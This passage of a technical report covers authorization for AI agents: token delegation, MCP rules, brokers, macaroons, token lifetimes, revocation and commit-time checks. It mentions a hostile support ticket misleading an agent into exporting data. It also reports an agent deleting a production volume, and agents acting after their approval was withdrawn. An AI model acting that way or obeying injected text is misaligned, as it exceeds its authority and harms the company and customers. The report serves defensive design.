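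The draft lets a program name the user in an unsigned message, if the issuer accepts that format. The issuer authenticates the program but relies solely on the program's claim about who the user is. A company that runs agents should probably disable this option for them.

Raut's extension adds a record of the agents involved. If the support agent passes work to the billing agent, the issuer replaces the token. The new token names the billing agent as the current actor and the support agent as the originator, and the hop count rises from 1 to 2. The company could then refuse payments after a certain number of hops. The token can also contain the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain, so an unverified outside agent can't gain trust by sending its request through a well-verified internal one. The issuer must not base any field that affects access on what an agent reports about itself.

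The extension conflicts with RFC 8693 in its use of "act". Raut always uses "act" to identify the agent that obtained the original access token, while in RFC 8693 the outermost "act" identifies the current agent. A service written for RFC 8693 would therefore apply the support agent's permissions to a call from the billing agent.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues' main draft was close to finished in late 2026. The working group's last call for objections was due to end on 10 April (IETF, 2026). According to the draft's status page, last updated on 21 August, the group had reached consensus and planned to submit the text to the IETF's steering group in December. Raut's extension was an individual proposal that no working group had adopted, and its May version was due to expire on 23 November. A company could build on the main draft now and expect small changes, but the extension could still change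 completely.

### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client requesting a token to name the server it intends to call. The server must reject any token issued for a different server, and it must not pass the client's token on to another service. If the support company's gateway is an MCP server, it gets a new token for the invoice service instead of forwarding the agent's token.

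Forwarding the original token would be simpler, but the invoice service would then have to accept tokens meant for the gateway. Anyone who held one could call the service directly and skip the gateway's checks. According to the protocol's security guidance, the service's log might also attribute the call to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

These rules leave several gaps for a company that wants one token per task. The audience identifies a server, not a tool, so if one server offers all four support tools, the audience check can't distinguish read_invoice from export_customers. Only the token's scopes or detailed permissions can do that.

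The scopes also tend to grow. When a call needs a scope the token lacks, the server names the missing scope, and the client should request a new token with that scope and all those it requested before. A support agent that sent one email in the morning would still request permission to send email in the afternoon. Repeating the earlier scopes avoids asking the user for the same consent twice, but it conflicts with least privilege. Silverlock lets a task gain scopes only within the limits set at its start. A company could also make the client start each task with an empty list of scopes.

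If the server doesn't name any scopes at first, the client requests every scope the server advertises. A server should therefore advertise only the few scopes needed for basic use.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules apply only to servers that clients reach over the web. A server on the user's own machine usually takes its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. A broad, permanent key can easily end up there, and the audience rules don't prevent this. Clients also send bearer tokens, so the standard flow doesn't include key binding. *EPOP* (2026), an early draft, proposes a form of key binding that would also work with MCP.

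### Giving the agent the token or keeping it at a broker

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent the token and let it call the invoice service directly. This works with ordinary software libraries and needs no extra component. But if the token is in the model's context, the model can copy it into an email or a log. Keeping it elsewhere in the agent's program is safer, though an agent that can run commands may still find it in a file or in memory.

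A credential broker, such as the gateway in the support example, adds the token only after the call has left the agent. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a similar component called a wallet. It runs as a separate process, accepts only fixed types of request and returns signed results without revealing the key. It also gives the same message for every refusal, because different messages would help an attacker work out which rule to get around.

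A broker prevents the agent from leaking the token but not from misusing it. The ticket's author doesn't need to steal a credential if the broker will add it to the hostile call. The broker should add a token only if the policy allows the call and the call goes to the address that the token belongs to. Otherwise the agent could send a call to the attacker's server, and the broker would deliver the token there. Some services also repeat parts of a request in their error messages, so the broker has to remove credentials from replies.

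The broker is an attractive target because it can get access to every service, and the agents stop working when it fails. Whether it is worth these risks depends mostly on the token. A leaked five-minute token for C-104's invoices exposes only one customer, and key binding makes even that unlikely. The case for a broker is much stronger when an old service accepts only a permanent key, because the company can't limit what the key gives access to and can only keep it away from the agent.

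### Macaroons

Only the issuer can produce a narrower version of the tokens described so far. A macaroon, a token design that Google researchers published in 2014, lets any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. It uses HMAC, a function that computes a fingerprint of a text with a secret key. Nobody can work out the key from the fingerprint.

Suppose the invoice service has a secret key K and gives the gateway a macaroon for all invoices. The gateway adds two conditions before it passes the macaroon on:

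- s₀ = HMAC(K, "invoices, number 812")
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "customer = C-104")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time before 10:05")

The agent receives the text of the macaroon, both conditions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add a third condition, such as "payment status only", by using s₂ as the next key, and give the new macaroon to the billing agent. It can't remove the time limit, because that would require s₁. Adding "customer = C-105" wouldn't give it access to that customer, since no request can be for both customers. The invoice service starts from K, recomputes the chain, compares the last value with the one it received and checks that every condition holds. It must reject the macaroon if it can't interpret a condition.

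The narrowing protects the company only if it happens before the agent gets the macaroon, because an agent that holds the version for all invoices can use it. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its conditions. Any service that can check a macaroon with K can also create one, whereas a service needs only the issuer's public key to check a signed JWT.

Subramanian and Sengupta narrow permissions similarly, using a chain of signed tokens that are also bound to keys. In their example, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000, and Atlas gives a flight agent permission to reserve seats for up to $1,500. The airline checks that each token in the chain is no broader than the one before. This is harder than checking a macaroon's conditions, because the airline needs rules for comparing each kind of limit. Checking each chain separately also doesn't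 limit total spending. If Atlas gave four agents $1,500 each, each agent's token would be narrower than Atlas's, but together the agents could spend $6,000.

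## Choosing how long a token lasts

Five minutes was an arbitrary choice for the token that gives access to C-104's invoices. A longer life would give a thief more time to use a stolen copy, while a shorter one would mean more requests to the authorization server and more interrupted work. The right balance depends on the danger, because expiry works well against theft but does little when hostile text has misled the agent that rightfully holds the token.

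### When a thief has the token

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to copy customer data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's website chatbot, which connected to customers' Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records. According to Salesloft's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

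Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the copying from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google, their employer, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens.

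The stolen tokens therefore worked for up to 12 days before anyone cancelled them. One victim, Cloudflare (2025), first heard of the problem on 23 August. The main advantage of expiry is that a stolen token stops working even if nobody has noticed the theft.

According to Cloudflare's timeline, the attacker first logged in at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and spent several days listing the types of record, counting them and looking up Salesforce's limits on requests. The export came on 17 August, more than four and a half days after the first login. If the attacker had held only a single five-minute token, they would have lost access on the first evening. But the export itself, which copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases, took only 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so an attacker who already knew what to ask for could have finished it before the token expired.

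The attacker was looking for more credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support tickets, where customers had pasted them. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens but replaced them all. Tokens that expired after five minutes would have stopped working long before anyone searched the tickets.

A token copied by a thief at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 2.5 minutes for a five-minute one. If the token were bound to a private key, a thief who copied the token but not the key couldn't use it.

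### When the agent itself is misled

In the support example, the model reads the hostile ticket and proposes the export seconds later, so the agent's token is still valid whether it lasts an hour or a minute. Issuing a new token for every call doesn't help either, because the gateway will request one for the export if the policy allows that call.

A company with time for only one improvement should usually narrow its tokens rather than shorten them. At 20 calls a minute, a misled agent with a five-minute token for all invoices can read 100 of them one by one, or perhaps all of them in one bulk request. With a one-hour token for customer C-104 alone, it can read only that customer's invoices.

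In the PocketOS case, the agent found a long-lived token on a disk. If the token had expired, it would have been useless to the agent. But the deletion took about nine seconds, so a fresh token with the same access would still have allowed it.

Expiry does prevent later misuse. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. If the support agent kept its email-sending token after its task ended, a hostile ticket could cause the agent to misuse it hours later.

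### Issuing tokens for 5,000 agents

Suppose the company runs 5,000 agents at once, each holding one token and making 20 calls a minute. If agents renew their tokens only at expiry, the load on the authorization server is

requests per second = number of agents ÷ token lifetime in seconds

- Hourly tokens: 5,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1.4 a second
- Five-minute tokens: 5,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 a second
- One token per call: 5,000 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,667 a second

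Shortening a token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes multiplies the load by 12, which an ordinary server can still handle. Issuing one token per call multiplies it by another 100. A company that gets its tokens from a cloud provider would then exceed the default quotas. AWS allows 600 requests a second to its token service for each account and region. Google Cloud allows each project 60,000 requests a minute (1,000 a second) for service account credentials, but only 6,000 token exchanges a minute. Companies can ask both providers for higher quotas. AWS advises customers whose token requests are being refused to reuse credentials and make them last longer, which is the opposite of what a company with very short tokens wants.

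The delay for each task is less of a problem. If a token takes 50 milliseconds to obtain, getting a new one for every call adds 10 seconds to a task with 200 calls in sequence. At 20 calls a minute, the task already takes ten minutes, so the delay adds less than 2%.

### When the authorization server is down

Suppose the authorization server fails for three minutes. Any agent whose token expires during the outage has to stop. If expiry times are spread evenly, the share of agents that stop is the length of the outage divided by the token's lifetime. That is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, for hourly tokens, and 3 ÷ 5, or 60% (3,000 of the 5,000 agents), for five-minute tokens. If each call needs its own token, every agent stops at its next call.

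Agents can avoid most of this by renewing early. If an agent requests a new token halfway through the old one's life and keeps retrying if the request fails, it will have at least half a lifetime left when an outage begins. For one-hour tokens that is 30 minutes, so no agent stops. For five-minute tokens, the time left when the outage begins is spread evenly between 2.5 and 5 minutes. Only the agents with less than 3 minutes left, 20% of the total (0.5 ÷ 2.5), will stop, each for at most 30 seconds.

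| Token | Requests a second, renewed at expiry | Agents stopped | Requests a second, renewed at half-life | Agents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.4 | 5% | 2.8 | none |
| Five minutes | 17 | 60% | 33 | 20% |
| Six minutes | 14 | 50% | 28 | none |
| One per call | 1,667 | all | – | – |

If tokens are renewed halfway through their lifetime, each should last at least twice as long as the outage it has to survive. This is why six-minute tokens do so much better than five-minute ones here.

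Early renewal also gives a thief more time to use a copied token, because the agent's current token is always in the first half of its life. A five-minute token copied at a random moment stays valid for another 3.75 minutes on average, instead of 2.5. For one-hour tokens, the average rises from 30 minutes to 45.

When the server recovers, the waiting agents all send their requests at once. If 3,000 of them receive five-minute tokens in the same second, they will all request new ones together five minutes later. Random lifetimes spread out these requests. Microsoft gives access tokens a random default lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes to prevent hourly spikes in traffic, according to its documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*.

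Extending a token's lifetime doesn't help a task that begins while the authorization server is down, because its agent has no token yet. If most tasks take two minutes, longer tokens will therefore help them little, and a second authorization server would be a better investment.

### Clocks that disagree

A service compares a token's expiry time with its own clock. If the invoice service's clock runs two minutes fast, a five-minute token lasts only three minutes. If the clock runs two minutes slow, the token lasts seven. A service with a slow clock may also reject a new token if it checks the time of issue, because that time is later than the time on its clock.

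Many systems add a margin to a token's lifetime so that they don't reject valid tokens when clocks differ. Microsoft adds five minutes to the configured lifetime of tokens in SAML, an older format that many web applications use for sign-in. That margin adds about 8% to the life of a one-hour token, but it would double the life of a five-minute one. A company that wants very short tokens therefore needs a smaller margin, perhaps 30 seconds, and synchronised clocks.

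### Expiry halfway through a change

Suppose the employee asks the agent to correct C-104's invoice. The agent has to cancel the old invoice, create a new one and email it. If the token expires between the first two steps and the agent can't get another token, C-104 has no invoice.

A token can also expire during a long read. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023) describes scripts that fetch tens of thousands of items and need ways to avoid a "401 Unauthorized" error when their token expires. A script can restart an interrupted read, but stopping partway through a change may leave records that contradict each other.

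AWS advises that programs get new credentials before the old ones expire, and some of its software libraries do this automatically. For a change with several steps, the gateway should also check before the first step that the token will last until the change is finished. If the invoice service can replace an invoice in a single call, an expired token can't leave the invoice partly replaced, because the call either makes the whole replacement or changes nothing.

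Approvals take much longer than tool calls. When the policy engine returns "ask", an employee may take twenty minutes to respond. A five-minute token issued before the employee is asked would expire during the wait, and a one-hour token could be stolen while it sat unused. The gateway should request the token only after the employee approves the call.

### Retries that repeat an action

An expired token can also cause an agent to repeat an action. Suppose the agent asks the invoice service to refund C-104. The service sends the money and then tries to record the refund in the ledger, but the token for that internal call has just expired. The ledger rejects the call, and the invoice service returns an error. If the gateway gets a new token and repeats the request, C-104 receives a second refund.

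The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique identifier for the action that the service stores. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result or finishes the missing step, without sending the money again. The gateway should create the key and keep it when the token changes. The token's own identifier, "jti", won't work because each new token has a different one.

The model can also cause a repeat by proposing the refund again after it receives the error. If the gateway derives the key from the task and the invoice number, both proposals get the same key. That would also block a second refund the employee intended on the same invoice, so that refund would need a new task.

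The gateway should renew tokens itself and pass an error to the model only when renewal fails. Shorter lifetimes produce more credential errors, and PocketOS's agent deleted the production volume while trying to fix a credential mismatch.

### Refresh tokens

Users won't sign in again every five minutes to keep an agent working, so OAuth servers often issue a second credential, called a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens while the user is away. The program never sends the refresh token to the service that holds the data, but anyone who steals it can usually exchange it too, unless the server requires some other proof. If the refresh token lasts 90 days, a thief could keep getting new access tokens for up to 90 days, however short-lived each one is.

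The Hacker News reports that the attacker in the Drift case stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens. If so, five-minute access tokens would have made little difference, because the attacker could have kept exchanging the refresh tokens for new access tokens until 20 August.

Refresh tokens last a long time by default. Salesforce's stay valid until a user or administrator revokes them. Microsoft's expire after 90 days without use but have no maximum age, and companies haven't been able to change these values since January 2021. Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends 15 minutes for access tokens and at most 90 days for refresh tokens. A newer setting, described in Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, cancels refresh tokens idle for 30 days. That would remove forgotten connections, but it wouldn't have stopped the Drift attacker,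 who was using the tokens.

In Salesforce, shortening a refresh token's lifetime doesn't end a running session, because Salesforce checks the limit only when a program presents the token. In its example, the refresh token expires after one hour, but a user who works for two hours isn't interrupted until the session itself ends.

The support company does not need refresh tokens. When a token is about to expire, the gateway presents the agent's SPIFFE credential again, and the authorization server checks that the task is still open before issuing another. The employee's sign-in token may expire during a long task, so when the task starts, the server should record the employee's authorization for that task alone, with an end time. If an outside service requires a refresh token, the broker should hold it so that the agent never sees it.

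### Asking the authorization server about every token

If a service checks a signed token without contacting the issuer, it can't detect that the token has been cancelled. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) calls this the revocation gap. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, usually applies a company's access rules only when it issues a token.

With introspection, the service sends the token to the authorization server on every call, and the server reports whether it is still active. The company can then use tokens that last an hour and still cut off an agent at its next call. Subramanian and Sengupta think that tokens checked offline are extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, and that the extra delay of an online check is acceptable in most cases.

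They are probably right about the delay, but it is the smallest drawback. Checking every call from 5,000 agents takes 1,667 requests a second, the same as issuing a token per call, and a three-minute outage again stops every agent. Google Cloud's default quota for introspection is 6,000 requests a minute, but these agents would need about 100,000.

A service can reuse each answer for a short time. If every agent calls a single service and it reuses each answer for 30 seconds, the load falls to 5,000 ÷ 30, or about 167 requests a second, but a cancelled token may work for up to 30 seconds longer. For rare, dangerous calls such as deletions, the service can request a new answer every time and add almost no load.

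Introspection doesn't detect a misled agent. The server will confirm that the token is active, because nobody has cancelled it.

### Longer tokens that an event can cancel

The authorization server can also notify services when something changes. Microsoft does this under the name continuous access evaluation. According to Microsoft, it had tried shorter lifetimes before and found that they made its products less reliable without eliminating the risks, though it gives no figures. A cancellation works like this:

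1. A program receives an access token that may last up to 28 hours.
2. An administrator revokes the user's sessions, and Entra sends an event to the services that subscribe to such events, for example Exchange, Microsoft's email service.
3. The program presents its token to Exchange. The token hasn't expired, but Exchange finds the event and refuses the call.
4. The refusal tells the program to discard its stored token and ask Entra for a new one. Entra checks all its conditions again and requires the user to sign in.

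Disabling an account, changing its password or detecting a high risk that someone has taken it over also cancels a token. With 28-hour tokens, 5,000 agents would need one new token about every 20 seconds, so a three-minute outage would stop around nine agents.

Microsoft aims for a response in nearly real time but says an event can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. At worst, then, a five-minute token would expire sooner if nobody renewed it. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day unless an administrator also revokes the user's sessions. Coverage also has gaps, including guest accounts and SharePoint, which stores files but ignores the event about high risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) accepts the reasoning behind 28-hour tokens only if all applications support the events. An application that doesn't support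 them would keep accepting a long token until it expires.

The events Microsoft lists also concern a user's account, so none of them occurs when the agent finishes with C-104's invoice or reads a hostile ticket. To give its agents long-lived tokens, a company would have to send its own event at the end of each task, and every service would have to act on it.

| Method | How long a cancelled token can work | Requests a second for 5,000 agents | Agents stopped by a three-minute outage |
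|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens, renewed at half-life | 5 minutes | 33 | 20% |
| Hourly tokens, checked at every call | until the next call | 1,667 | all |
| 28-hour tokens, cancelled by event | up to 15 minutes if the service gets the event, otherwise 28 hours | 0.05 | 0.2% |

For most agents, a token lifetime of five to ten minutes with early renewal is the best compromise, because services only have to check the expiry time. A company can add introspection for its few most dangerous calls.

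### What the large providers allow

A company that runs its own authorization server can choose any lifetime. Cloud providers set limits:

| Provider | Default | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, temporary role | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 12 hours |
| Google Cloud, service account | 1 hour | none stated | 1 hour, or 12 if the company allows it |
| Microsoft Entra, access token | 60 to 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 day, or 28 hours with cancellation by event |

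A program that requests a token from Google can specify its lifetime in seconds, according to Google Cloud's reference page *Method*. When a program uses one AWS role to take on another, AWS limits the session in the second role to one hour.

Companies that specialise in sign-in set very different minimum token lifetimes. Okta enforces a minimum of five minutes, including for AI agents, and says a lower minimum for agents is on its roadmap. Auth0's *Minimum Lifetime of an Access Token* gives a minimum of one second.

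Some of these settings are easy to get wrong. In Entra, a lifetime set for the whole organisation overrides one set for a single application, so a ten-minute limit on the agent's application may have no effect. The configured lifetime doesn't apply to programs that use continuous access evaluation, and they may receive a 28-hour token. Companies can't configure token lifetimes for managed identities, the accounts that Microsoft's cloud maintains for programs. In Okta, changing the lifetime affects every program that uses the same authorization server, so agents should have their own server.

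If the minimum lifetime is too long, the company can limit what the credential can access instead. AWS lets the caller attach a session policy, which can only reduce what the role permits. For example, a 15-minute credential that only allows reading one customer's folder is safer than a one-minute credential for the whole store.

### Matching the lifetime to the task

The lifetimes below are judgements based on these calculations, not experimental results. They apply when the token covers only the task and work already started may continue after the token expires.

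| Task | Lifetime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read one customer's invoice | 5 minutes, no renewal | The call takes seconds, and a new question starts a new task. |
| Send an email or refund that a person must approve | 5 minutes or less, issued after approval and valid for one use | The wait is over, and a second use would repeat the action. |
| Replace an invoice in several steps | Twice the usual duration, checked before the first step | Expiry halfway would leave the customer without an invoice. |
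| Search documents for an hour | 10 minutes, renewed at half-life until the task ends | The agent survives a five-minute outage, and each renewal checks that the task is still open. |
| Run the finance team's nightly export | The usual running time plus half, issued at the start | The duration is predictable, and nobody is there to restart a failed job. |
| Delete production data or backups | The shortest the provider allows, issued after approval and checked with the authorization server | Such calls are rare, so the extra check costs almost nothing. |
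| Use an old service that accepts only a permanent key | No expiry available; the broker holds the key and the company replaces it regularly | Replacing the key is the only way to end a stolen copy's life. |

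## Withdrawing permission from work under way

When a token expires or is revoked, an agent can no longer use it to start new work, but this does not stop work already under way. A company that wants to end a task early therefore has to stop that work as well as revoke the token.

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to refund $200 to C-104. The payment service checks the token, sets the money aside and queues the refund to be paid overnight. At five o'clock the employee learns that a colleague has already credited the customer, and cancels the task. The support application confirms the cancellation, the authorization server revokes the token, and the agent's process exits. At two in the morning, a worker program at the payment service still pays the refund. The worker doesn't need the agent's token, because the payment service checked it when it accepted the job.

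Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, build their argument on a counterexample of this kind, in which a queued message and a reservation at another service outlive all three stop signals. Each signal is true, but it covers less than the employee probably assumes:

| Signal | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The application confirms the cancellation | It accepted the request to stop | Queued jobs and other agents carry on |
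| The server revokes the token | Services that check this token's status will refuse it | Credentials derived from it and jobs already accepted still work |
| The agent's process exits | One program has ended | Queues, timers and other services act without it |

An agent can also acquire things that carry their own permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe a purchase that includes a credential. A refund returns the money, but the credential keeps working until somebody deletes it. They propose holding every new credential in a broker until the broker has checked what the credential allows. This would also give the company a list of credentials to remove later.

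### What cancelling a run stops

Even inside the agent's own program, cancelling a run may not stop a tool's action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, used small programs without a language model to test six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In every framework, Khan found at least one kind of tool whose action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

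In the Python frameworks, the tools that kept going ran in a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt. Asynchronous tools stopped properly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but not in the JavaScript version of LangGraph. An employee who clicks "cancel" can't see which kind of tool is running. OpenAI's kit handles the related problem of time limits better. It doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer at least learns in advance that the tool can't be stopped partway.

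Rejecting an action can fail in a similar way. Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but the pause stopped only one branch of the run, and an action on a parallel branch went ahead while the person was still deciding. With live models and three tasks chosen to provoke the problem, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It should be much rarer in ordinary work, because on a standard benchmark the models mostly made their changes one at a time.

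When Khan sent every action through a separate gate outside the framework, none of the 1,200 runs leaked, and the gate added about a millisecond per change. The support company's gateway could likewise refuse every call from a cancelled task. That wouldn't stop C-104's refund, which passed the gateway hours earlier.

### Revocations that don't reach every gateway

A company with several gateways also has to make sure each revocation reaches all of them. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways and two relay programs that each passed revocations to four of them. They then cut one relay's connection to its gateways. The relay still confirmed each revocation and saved it to disk, so the sender recorded a successful delivery even though the relay could not pass the revocation on.

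The four isolated gateways kept accepting the revoked permission. In each of 30 rounds, the 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, took effect after the revocation. A second set of machines gave the same result. When the connection worked, no calls took effect after the revocation. The share of calls that took effect depended on how many were assigned to the isolated gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

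The same thing happened with two copies of OPA when the researchers cut one off from updates. In another test, a live agent that chose its own calls made 145 changes after revocations that hadn't reached the gateways, and none after revocations that had.

Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the change and the services' own records show no later effects. Even then, the result covers only the listed gateways and the period observed, so a gateway missing from the list would still accept the permission.

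### Closing one permission at every service

The remedy that Zhu and Wang propose for the counterexample has the cumbersome name "root-scoped authorization quiescence". The root is the original permission, here the employee's request for a refund. Quiescence means that nothing can start a new effect under that permission, although the rest of the system keeps working. The company reaches that state in six steps:

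1. It permanently records that the permission has ended. From then on, the authorization server issues nothing new under it.
2. It lists everything that depends on the permission, including tokens, queued jobs, timers, reservations and tasks at other agents.
3. It installs a fence at each service. The service then refuses to carry out any action under the old permission, even if the job was already in its queue. An action that the service had committed to before the fence may finish, but the service must issue a receipt for it.
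4. It accounts for every message between services by its own number. Otherwise, two services could both report empty queues while a job was travelling from one to the other.
5. Each service signs a report of its fence, its remaining work and its receipts.
6. A separate program compares the reports and returns one of three answers: stopped, still active, or impossible to tell. Waiting longer never turns either of the last two into "stopped".

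In the refund example, the third step stops the worker from paying C-104 at two in the morning, because the payment service checks the fence and refuses the payment.

The worker may also be paying the finance team's refunds under a separate permission, and shutting it down would stop those too. *VERA* (2026) says that withdrawing a delegation should remove access only from agents that no other valid delegation reaches. But the worker must not use the finance team's permission to pay C-104's refund. Zhu and Wang let a job continue only if another current permission covers that exact job and the system explicitly switches the job to it.

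The test suite has 17 cases. In two, the company only cancelled the task, and in one it ended the permission without installing a fence. The late effect went through in all three. With a fence, the service refused the same effect in two cases. It also refused after a restart and when a program tried to use an out-of-date copy of the records. In two cases with missing evidence, the verdict was "impossible to tell". A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 falsified records.

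The cases with and without a fence were otherwise alike, so they are good evidence that the fence stopped the late effect. They don't show that the method works across real companies, because everything ran locally, the "effects" were entries in a file, and no outside payment service, queue or MCP server took part. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and their expected results. The cases leave open whether a commercial provider would build such a fence, which is probably the harder question.

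### Between the check and the effect

A task can also lose its permission when nobody is trying to stop it. An agent may read an approval and submit a change a minute later, after the owner has withdrawn the approval or edited the record it concerned. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks permission again at the last point where it can still prevent the change from taking effect. The check and the change must happen as one indivisible step, or the task could lose its permission between them.

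The check uses up to five kinds of evidence. For an agent that wants to change the status of support ticket 42, they are:

| Evidence | Question | For ticket 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Is there a live approval for exactly this change? | Approval 3 permits the new status |
| Premise | Are the facts behind the approval still true? | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependency | Have the required earlier steps finished? | The approval is final |
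| Binding | Is this the request that the approval describes? | The ticket, action and content match |
| Eligibility | May this run still act? | Nobody has cancelled it |

A service always needs the grant and the binding. Its policy states which of the others apply.

All the evidence a service checks has to belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 when a ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, moving it to version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8 and later withdraws it, but never withdraws approval 3. A service that checks each item separately will find a live grant from approval 3 and a premise from approval 4 that matches the current version. Both are genuine, but no live approval covers the change at version 8.

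Santos-Grueiro's solution is to label each piece of evidence with the approval it supports and reject any set that mixes evidence for different approvals. One complete set is enough, so if approval 4 were still live, the change could go ahead even though approval 3 was out of date.

Checking an approval and making the change in one indivisible step is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the tickets, because neither can lock the other's records. The approval service can instead issue a short-lived reservation that is valid once, for one exact change. The ticket service marks the reservation as used in the same step as it makes the change. A reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the approval is withdrawn, so its lifetime should be very short. In tests on cloud machines, with sixteen programs changing separate records at once, about 96% of changes finished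 within a 100-millisecond reservation and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. With a 300-millisecond reservation, a change could therefore still go through up to about a third of a second after its approval was withdrawn.

### Approvals that failed and what a final check changed

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all for faults the vendors have since fixed. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product did. Cursor, for example, showed users a command to approve but hid its arguments. In the other five, the product still relied on the approval after something had changed, as when OpenClaw ran a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it.

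Seven of the 17 repairs made the product record or display more of what the user was approving. A later check wouldn't have helped in those cases if the approval stayed vague. The advisories cover only faults that someone found and reported, so they don't show how common such failures are.

In another study, agents built on OpenHands, an open-source coding system, fixed two old bugs, tested the code and published it. In some runs, the owner withdrew an agent's approval to publish to production after the agent had read it, without telling the agent. One version of the publishing service checked only that the target hadn't changed. It published all twelve revoked changes from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The code passed its tests every time, so a benchmark that measured only success would have given these runs a perfect score. The protected version checked the approval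 in the same step as publication. It published none of the revoked changes and all twelve changes whose approval was still valid.

That contrast follows from the design, since only one version checked the approval. The agents' reaction to the refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 runs, the agent published to staging, for which it had separate approval, and in the other it stopped. The instructions named staging as the fallback, so agents without such guidance may do worse. Two other models, Qwen and Gemma, rarely got as far as publishing.

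Telling the agent about a change helps, but it can't replace the check. On other tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol finished without authority in 25 of 36 runs when it got no notice and in 1 of 36 when it did. For Gemma, the number fell from 34 to 10. A status tool helped only the models that used it. It reduced GPT's number from 25 to 2, but Sonnet's only from 30 to 22. The owner can also withdraw an approval after the agent last checks the status.

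An agent can also make its own approval out of date. In a test with the LangChain framework, all five models submitted two changes together, both approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8. LangChain alone still applied the second change in all five cases, while the protected setup refused it each time. The refusal follows the policy, but an approver who saw both changes together may have wanted both. A company could avoid such refusals by letting one approval cover the pair.

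Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, added little delay, taking 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request than a simpler program that made the same checks. The whole path, including the reservation and the change itself, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is the more relevant figure for a company that has no such check today.

### What revocation can't reach

All these methods depend on the service that carries out the effect to enforce them. If the payment service has one route that skips the fence, the refund can still go through on that route. Commit-time authorization also fails if the policy leaves out a relevant fact, such as a change to the customer's bank account since the approval.

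Many outside services offer no fence, no way to query a pending job and no fixed time after which the job lapses. The company may be unable to tell a service that has dropped the refund from one that will pay it tonight, so Zhu and Wang accept "impossible to tell" as the only sound answer. The company can keep the refund in its own queue until it is due, then check the permission again before submitting it. This doesn't help once the provider has the request, but it shortens the time during which nobody can stop the refund.

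A timeout causes a similar problem. If the payment service never replied, revoking the permission blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends asking the service about the original request and treating the task's allowance as possibly spent until the service answers.

Revoking permission does not undo what the agent has already done. C-104 can still read an email that the agent sent by mistake. Blocking the agent's access to invoices does not delete the copies it has already put into drafts and notes. If the refund has gone out, getting the money back is a new action that needs its own permission.

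### An order for shutting down a task

No experiment has compared different orders. The one below follows from the failures above, and uses the cancelled refund as its example.

1. Mark the task as closed in the record that the gateway and the authorization server consult. The gateway then refuses new calls, and the server stops issuing and renewing tokens for the task.
2. Tell every gateway and service to refuse the task's identifier, and wait until each one confirms that it is doing so. A message that says "delivered" isn't enough.
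3. Stop the agent and any agents it called, then cancel queued jobs, timers and reservations. If another task also needs one of those jobs, move the job to that task's permission first, and check that the permission covers it.
4. Revoke the remaining tokens, including refresh tokens, and delete any accounts, servers or credentials that the agent acquired.
5. Ask each service about requests that never received an answer. Until the payment service replies, count the $200 as paid.
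6. Record the task as stopped, still active or unknown. If it is unknown, a named person should follow it up with the provider.
7. Repair the damage as a new task with its own permission. If the agent was halfway through replacing an invoice, for example, C-104 may now have none.

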